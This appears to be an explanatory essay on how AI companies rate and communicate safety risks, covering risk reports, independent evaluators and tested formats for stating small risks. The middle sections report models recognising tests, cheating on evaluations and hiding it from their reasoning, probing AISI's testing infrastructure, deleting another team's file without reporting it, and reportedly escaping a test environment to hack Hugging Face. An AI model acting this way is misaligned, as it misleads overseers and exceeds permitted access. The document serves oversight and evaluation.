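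*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is the largest of these reviews and covers every device cleared up to December 2025. The researchers ran an automated search of a medical research database and followed links from the agency's summaries to registered trials. They could have missed a study that didn't name the product, or a trial that no summary linked to. Even if they missed nine out of ten devices tested on patient outcomes, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of those cleared.

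Longer summaries might not help much. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) suggests that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give readers little basis for judging whether a device is fair. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### The disappearing medical disclaimer

The specialist documents have multiplied, but chatbots have largely stopped adding warnings to their medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. When models interpreted medical images such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The paper calls the decline concerning and recommends that developers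 make disclaimers compulsory and adapt them to the severity of the case.

How much this matters depends on whether disclaimers change what people do. Sharma and colleagues counted what models wrote but did not measure how patients responded. The AutonoDrive experiment is discouraging, since many drivers overrated the car despite understanding the warning. Researchers could test the effect of disclaimers directly and fairly easily by giving people the same medical answer with or without one and counting how many then call a doctor.

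"I am not a doctor" doesn't disclose residual risk any more than the advice to double-check an answer does, so patients who no longer see it have lost a reminder but not much information. The proposal to adapt disclaimers to the case seems more promising than the old practice, because readers can learn something about their question from a warning that appears only when the question is risky.

### What "very low" means

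Anthropic rates its catastrophic risks in words. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rates the danger that a misaligned model, one acting against its developer's intentions, might help cause a catastrophe. The February Risk Report used almost the same words. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the change in August. The definitions shifted a little between documents, but the ratings address much the same danger.

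| Date | Rating of the risk from misaligned models |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

In April the risk went up and the label stayed the same. A reader can't tell whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold.

The February report's summary attaches no probability to its ratings. It comes closest when describing the harm it prioritizes, which is sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. A 50% increase here is proportional, so it would raise a 1% chance to 1.5% or a 10% chance to 15%. The summary doesn't indicate which of these starting points is closer to the actual likelihood.

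Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for not giving a number, since there is no count of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and the guidance on medical devices recommends words over numbers when data are poor. But Anthropic presumably had some range in mind when it chose "very low" over "low". If it published that range and labelled it as a judgment, readers would at least know whether it meant 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

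The August report sets out its reasoning more formally, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. It defines the risk from each kind of misalignment as the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts this as true by definition but doubts that it is useful when nobody can measure the three terms. The report describes them with judgments such as "low" and "very unlikely". Those judgments also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models turned out to be good at acting covertly, many of its other claims would fail too.

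These claims led to a rating of "very low", which Anthropic then raised to "low" because it had become less certain. Raising it was prudent, but anyone who sees only the rating can't tell whether the risk increased or Anthropic became less sure of its assessment. The February report was clearer about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons: "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

Such a rating is hard to prove wrong. A year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The April update helps by including a section on observations that could change its assessment, and the claims that support a rating can also turn out to be false.

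Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, these filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 report, nine months into that gap, listed the filters among its protections and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later revised that rating retroactively, though to no higher than "low". This doesn't show that a contractor got help with a weapon, but it does show that Anthropic had based a risk rating partly on a safeguard that wasn't fully working. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it could have kept private.

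Another rating may have been right without adequate evidence. The February report called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument for this rating rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no". METR also objected to how the survey framed its questions and to the lack of finer-grained answers.

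METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An advertiser that made a claim before it had enough evidence could break the FTC's substantiation rule. In an earlier review, however, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's separate sabotage report on the same model mostly represented its evidence clearly.

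### Why a developer's own tests can understate risk

A developer decides which dangers to test for. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models, and argues that each is unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. Success against them is weak evidence that the safeguards would work against a danger nobody thought of.

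How hard the developer looks also matters. In February, Anthropic's automated monitors read at least 10% of the prompts that most staff sent to its coding tool. A sample of exactly 10% would have a 59% chance of missing a behavior that occurred in only five prompts. Staff might notice the behavior themselves, but Anthropic wrote that it had made only a modest effort to check how reliable their reports were. It had no comparable monitoring for sabotage among outside customers.

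Evidence from one model may not carry over to the next. Anthropic has argued that a new Claude model is unlikely to have dangerous goals because earlier models showed no sign of them. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger than those between previous releases.

A newer problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its developer would measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 1%, even though the true rate is 5%.

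In its August report, Anthropic concedes that models' awareness of being tested partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz thinks the damage could be much greater, because a model with dangerous goals would have the most reason to behave well when watched. He puts more value on trial use inside the company, if it is properly monitored. Ordinary work is presumably harder to mistake for a test.

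Models also cheat on tests, which can distort results in the opposite direction. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to follow set rules while hacking into a simulated system to find a hidden code. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to break those rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. A model that succeeds this way looks more capable than it is, so a developer could overstate its hacking ability and miss its tendency to break rules.

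In one case, AISI had accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. A system card that relied on a model's account of its own conduct would therefore rest on weak evidence. AISI instead counted cheating with an automated monitor, and it treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

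### Gray Swan's cheating tests

Independent testers can give every company's models the same tests. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and uses it to publish results from 17 sets of tests. It keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a set of tests that measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

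| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The figures for the three Google models differ so much that a company's name is a poor guide to how its agents behave.

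Differences near the top of the table mean little. If Gray Swan ran each model 500 times, a rate of 0.8% would be four instances of cheating, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.0%, a range that includes Sol's rate. The range would be wider still if repeated runs of one scenario tended to give the same result. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

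Astra's chance of cheating at work may differ from its 0.8% test rate, because it depends on how often real tasks offer a tempting shortcut. Astra has the lowest cheating rate, but its developer also reports that it has become more aware of tests. A model can recognize a test even when the items are kept secret to prevent memorization. Some of Astra's lead could therefore come from behaving better when it thinks it is being tested, and how much can't be determined from the published rates.

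Cheating on small tasks is still worth measuring. Some evidence supports the claim in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. It also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

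The tracker's results on weapons show again how much a risk figure depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per person. Attempts to get Astra to help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Gray Swan tests finished models from outside. In October 2026, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

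METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for much of what that evidence shows.

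The access also exposed an overclaim. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out this doubt. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

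Who should pay the evaluators is unsettled. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic has disclosed the payment, whereas the FTC accused Evolv of hiding its part in a supposedly independent test. Even with disclosure, a firm with that much business at stake has a reason to be lenient.

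OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. New models come out every few months, so after a long delay a report could describe a model that most customers have stopped using.

Irene Solaiman is policy chief at Hugging Face, which is in talks with Anthropic about a role as an evaluator. She says that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. For now, outsiders would struggle to repeat Gray Swan's checks, because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, or METR's, because Anthropic has withheld most of METR's best evidence.

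## How to state a small risk: tested formats and a worked example

Anthropic's "very low" could mean a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Medicine leaflets and climate reports have used similar words for years, and researchers have measured how people read them.

### What people hear in "rare" and "very unlikely"

In 1998, the European Commission suggested standard terms for side effects in medicine leaflets. A "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people who take the drug, an "uncommon" one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a "rare" one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Patients expect much higher rates. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 people taking cholesterol-lowering statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18% on average,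 while those who read the equivalent number put it at 2.1%, which is still at least 20 times too high.

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomized trials of such leaflets. People overestimated the risks with both words and numbers, but much more with words. In the experiment reported in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, the gap was widest for the least likely side effects. Patients given a number also choose different words from the Commission's. *Risk communication in clinical trials* asked patients to label a risk of 1 in 4,000, which is officially "rare". Only 24% chose "rare", and 34% chose "uncommon".

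The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10% and "very likely" for one above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses, that asked people what probabilities they thought sentences with such phrases conveyed. In every sample, answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so small risks sounded larger than they were. If people read AI companies' ratings the same way, many will take "very low" to mean a higher risk than the company means, so a vague rating can understate the system's safety.

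Adding a number to a phrase such as "low risk" helps if people see the number. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports, which use an official scale that assigns a percentage range to each phrase. When the range stood in brackets beside the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", people's interpretations overlapped with the official range by 66% on average, compared with 32% when they saw no number. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a box that appeared when people moved the mouse over the phrase helped much. In an earlier study of climate reports, people clicked such a link only one time in eight. Most customers will probably miss the number if a company puts "low risk" on its product page and the number in a 186-page report.

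Leaving out the official term and giving only the numerical range may be better still. Yang and colleagues review a trial of 339 people in which adding the term to the range raised people's estimates for every side effect, though only four of the increases were statistically significant.

### Frequencies, percentages and denominators

Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, summarize 1,119 findings from 316 papers. They conclude that no single format is best for every purpose, but they find strong evidence against some, including verbal terms and "1 in X".

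A risk of "1 in 10" tends to worry people more than "10 in 100", although the two are equal. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed how large risks seem in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, and counted 16 findings that showed this effect and 6 that did not. A risk seems equally large whether it is stated as a percentage or as a rate such as "10 in 100". A chart that shows only the people harmed makes a risk look larger than one that shows everybody.

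Very small risks need decimals when written as percentages. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews a large study in which people remembered whole numbers best, and their recall got worse with each decimal place up to three. That favors "3 in 10,000" over "0.03%". *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports that people also find it easier to calculate the difference between two risks from rates than from percentages. Calculations with rates are easier when the denominators match, so a company that gives its own rate per 10,000 should give its comparator's rate per 10,000 too.

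Any format can leave out whom the number describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of decision aids, criticizes the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". It recommends specifying that 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes every year.

### Relative and absolute differences

A relative figure gives a change as a proportion, such as "30% fewer", without the starting risk. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, asked 2,978 people to imagine that they had high cholesterol and could take a daily statin for $50 a month. The pills would cut their ten-year risk of heart disease by 30%, from 6% to about 4%. Of the people shown the relative figure, 74% chose the pills, compared with between 51% and 56% for each of five absolute formats.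 More people chose the pills when shown the relative figure, regardless of how much importance they had earlier given to heart disease, the cost and the bother of a daily pill.

Wording affects doctors' choices too. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of 132 general practitioners said they would take a drug that halved their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years. Only 18% of another 136 said they would take one that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both questions described the same benefit, but the first did not show that the risk was only 2%, and the second made it easy to miss that the drug would prevent half of the deaths. Saying that the drug lowers the risk "from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100" conveys both facts.

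Even professional buyers may misunderstand a fairly worded statement of risk. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, most dentists misjudged the benefit of a treatment in either format. Some had read that it was 50% effective against a 4% risk of losing several teeth, and many of them concluded that it would help 50 patients in every 100, when it would help only two. A company should do this arithmetic for its customers.

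Relative figures can also exaggerate danger. In 1995, British doctors and newspapers heard that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. According to Büchter and colleagues, the absolute increase was 0.014%, or about 1.4 in 10,000.

### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American doctors, designed a one-page table called the drug facts box. It covers one use of one drug and puts the numbers for benefits and harms side by side. The box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows that the two main trials together found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. It also gives numbers for harms such as swelling or bleeding in the brain.

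In a trial that Schwartz and Woloshin published in 2009, 68% of people who saw drug facts boxes for two heartburn drugs chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual small print from drug advertisements. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reports that the box improved both comprehension and decisions in randomized trials.

It is less clear which feature of the box helps. In two of Schwartz's experiments, risks seemed smaller in the box than in dense text, but Ancker and colleagues point out that the versions differed in several ways. Other comparisons of tables with text have given mixed results. Woloshin and Schwartz found that people answered questions about a box more accurately when it used percentages rather than rates per 1,000, so the case for "3 in 10,000" is not conclusive.

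These trials involved medicines, so a company that made a similar box for an AI system would need to test it on its own users. In American tests of a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, Yang and colleagues report that 98% of 710 people understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help. A company that measured only average understanding of its label could miss that users had misunderstood the most important instruction.

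### Eight items and a reason for each

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot called HealthChat. Doctors review 40,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 12 with a harmful answer, or 3 in 10,000 (95% interval about 1.6 to 5.2). The same doctors review 40,000 calls to a nurses' telephone line about similar questions and find 16 harmful answers, or 4 in 10,000. The table applies the parts of a complete safety claim to this result and adds known failures, unknowns and a correction trigger.

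| Item | Why readers need it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Named harm | "Mistake" covers both a typing error and an overdose | An answer that could seriously injure someone who followed it |
| Version and setting | The count may not apply to other releases or users | HealthChat 4.2, used by adults in Britain |
| Count and exposure | Readers can check the rate and see how much evidence supports it | 12 in 40,000 conversations |
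| Range | A later figure inside the range comes as less of a surprise | 1.6 to 5.2 in 10,000 |
| Fair comparator | People need to know the risk of what they would use instead | Nurses, 4 in 10,000 |
| Known failures | An average hides the uses with the highest risk | Seven of the 12 answers gave a wrong dose for a child |
| What is not known | The range covers only chance variation | How many harmful answers the doctors missed |
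| Correction trigger | Readers can tell when the figure no longer stands | 21 or more harmful answers in a later 40,000 |

The known failures can matter more than the average. Suppose 2,000 of the conversations were about medicine doses for children, and seven of those contained harmful answers. That is 35 in 10,000, more than ten times the overall rate, while the rate in the other 38,000 conversations was about 1.3 in 10,000. The company should try to fix this fault before it publishes anything, and until it does, an honest statement has to mention children's doses.

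A risk statement should describe uncertainty about the number and uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it in separate sentences. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, call the first kind direct, which a range can express, and the second indirect. Their example of omitting the second kind is the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, which removed some of the intelligence analysts' warnings or left them unclear. A company's marketing department could easily do the same to its researchers' caveats, so one of the researchers should approve the final wording.

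The company can calculate where to set the trigger. If the true rate stays at 3 in 10,000, a new review of 40,000 conversations will find 21 or more harmful answers only about 1% of the time. If the rate doubles, the review will find 21 or more about 75% of the time. A lower trigger would catch more real increases but cause more false alarms.

### Three versions of the same result

An overclaim might read "HealthChat is 99.97% safe and makes 25% fewer dangerous errors than nurses." Both numbers follow from the data, but "safe" doesn't specify the harm or the unit, and a gap of four errors doesn't establish that HealthChat is safer than the nurses. If the two were equally safe, a gap at least that large would appear more than half the time.

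The evasive version is "HealthChat can make mistakes. Always consult a medical professional." It would need no change if the rate rose a hundredfold.

A calibrated version takes more room:

> In January, doctors checked 40,000 randomly chosen conversations between HealthChat 4.2 and adults in Britain. In 12 of them, HealthChat gave an answer that could have caused serious injury if someone had followed it. That is 3 in every 10,000 conversations, and the true rate is probably between 1.6 and 5.2. Nurses on a telephone line gave such answers in 4 of every 10,000 calls with similar questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Seven of HealthChat's 12 harmful answers gave a wrong medicine dose for a child. We do not know how many people act on harmful answers, or how many such answers the doctors missed. We will publish a correction within seven days if a later check of 40,000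 conversations finds 21 or more, or if we learn that an answer has injured someone.

Few users will read all of that, so the company needs a shorter version beside the chat box:

> About 3 in 10,000 HealthChat conversations contain advice that could seriously hurt someone. If 10,000 people each used it once a week, about 150 of them would get such advice within a year. Don't use HealthChat to work out a dose for a child.

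The second sentence is there because most people will have more than one conversation. It assumes that every conversation carries the same risk, and it keeps the same denominator so readers can compare the two figures.

A hospital that wants to offer HealthChat to its patients needs the full statement and a forecast for its own volume. At 20,000 conversations a month, it should expect about six harmful answers a month, or between three and ten allowing for uncertainty in the rate. Its patients may be sicker than the average user, so the forecast could be too low. A small local check would be too imprecise to settle this. The hospital could do better by asking the company for the rate among patients like its own, and for a contract that requires notice of every correction.

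A regulator needs to know the total number of conversations affected. If people have 2 million conversations with HealthChat a month, about 600 will contain a harmful answer, with a range of roughly 310 to 1,050. The regulator should also ask how the company chose the conversations for review and how reliably the doctors identified harmful answers. The company could test the doctors by planting answers it knows to be harmful. If they caught only 80% of those, the best estimate would rise from 600 to 750 a month.

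### The first statement after an incident

Suppose a child then goes to hospital after a parent follows a dose from HealthChat. The company will know little at first, but people will want to hear from it at once. It could write:

> On 3 March, a seven-year-old went to hospital after a parent followed an answer from HealthChat 4.2 and gave ten times the correct dose. The hospital told us yesterday, and last night we stopped HealthChat from answering questions about children's doses. We don't yet know why it gave this answer or whether other families received one like it. In our January check, wrong doses for children were the most common harmful error. We are searching all conversations since this version came out, and will publish our findings by noon on 12 March, even if the search is not finished.

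In the statement, the company admits that it already knew about this kind of error, which is the fact that reflects worst on it. Cruise left out its own worst fact when it described its crash without mentioning that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Setting a date for the next report also lets the company avoid guessing at a cause, and outsiders can tell if the report doesn't appear.

The company should wait until the follow-up report to say that harmful answers are rare, because by then it will know whether the January rate still holds. The public may well overestimate HealthChat's risk after the incident, since Ancker and colleagues report several experiments in which stories about people who were harmed made a risk seem larger although the number stayed the same. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* (Balog‐Way, McComas and Besley, 2020) likewise finds that researchers recommend different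 approaches depending on the stage of an event, such as a product recall, and on whether trust is high or low.

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing bad news about yourself before somebody else does. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested it in 2005 with news stories about an organization in a crisis. Readers found its spokespeople more credible when the organization had disclosed the problem itself, and readers who found them more credible considered the crisis less severe. This gives companies a reason to speak first, but also gives regulators a reason to be careful, since early disclosure doesn't make the underlying problem any smaller.

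The advantage can disappear if the disclosure looks like a trick. In a 2003 mock-trial experiment, Lara Dolnik and two colleagues found that jurors stopped favoring the side that had revealed its own weakness once the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic. These experiments compare disclosing a problem with having someone else expose it, so they don't cover problems that nobody else would have found, which are common with chatbots. A company might well lose by disclosing such a problem, but it would still owe the warning to the people at risk.

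### Do people ignore numbers?

Ordinary people misread numbers, but they don't necessarily ignore them. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, only 9% to 50% of the people who received a number could give the correct probability. People who received words were further off, though, and less satisfied with the information. In Carling and colleagues' experiment, people who cared more about avoiding heart disease were more likely to choose the pills, whichever format they saw, so they were evidently using the numbers. They were an educated group, and 63% had at least 17 years of schooling. The climate readers who didn't click the link suggest that people often ignore numbers because they never see them.

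The objection is stronger for behavior. Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of medicine information, and none directly demonstrated fewer medication errors or injuries. A company can therefore expect a good statement to improve people's understanding, but it would be overclaiming if it said the statement itself makes them safer.

### Does candour drive people to something worse?

The other objection is that stating an honest rate will frighten people away from a product that is safer than the alternative. The leaflet trials are some evidence against this, because people who saw the risk in numbers were more willing to take the drug than people who saw it in words. The difference was 0.39 points on a six-point scale for rare side effects and 1.45 points for very common ones. But the trials only compared two ways of disclosing a risk, so they don't show whether people would have been more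 willing to take the drug if they had been told nothing.

The women who stopped taking the pill in 1995 show that the danger is real, but they were frightened by a relative figure. The absolute figure would probably have frightened fewer. Wording can also affect how people feel after they accept a product. In a placebo trial that Yang and colleagues describe, 54.5% of people who read the standard warning blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a more positive one. HealthChat's company could fairly add that the doctors found no harmful answer in 9,997 of every 10,000 conversations.

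The comparator is the best answer to this objection, provided it is what people would really use instead. Some of HealthChat's users would call a nurse, but others would search the web or do nothing, and the company has no error rate for either of those. A parent who reads the packet instead of asking HealthChat about doses is probably safer, but one who waits until morning instead of asking about chest pain may not be. The company should therefore make clear that its warning about children's doses applies only to questions about those doses.
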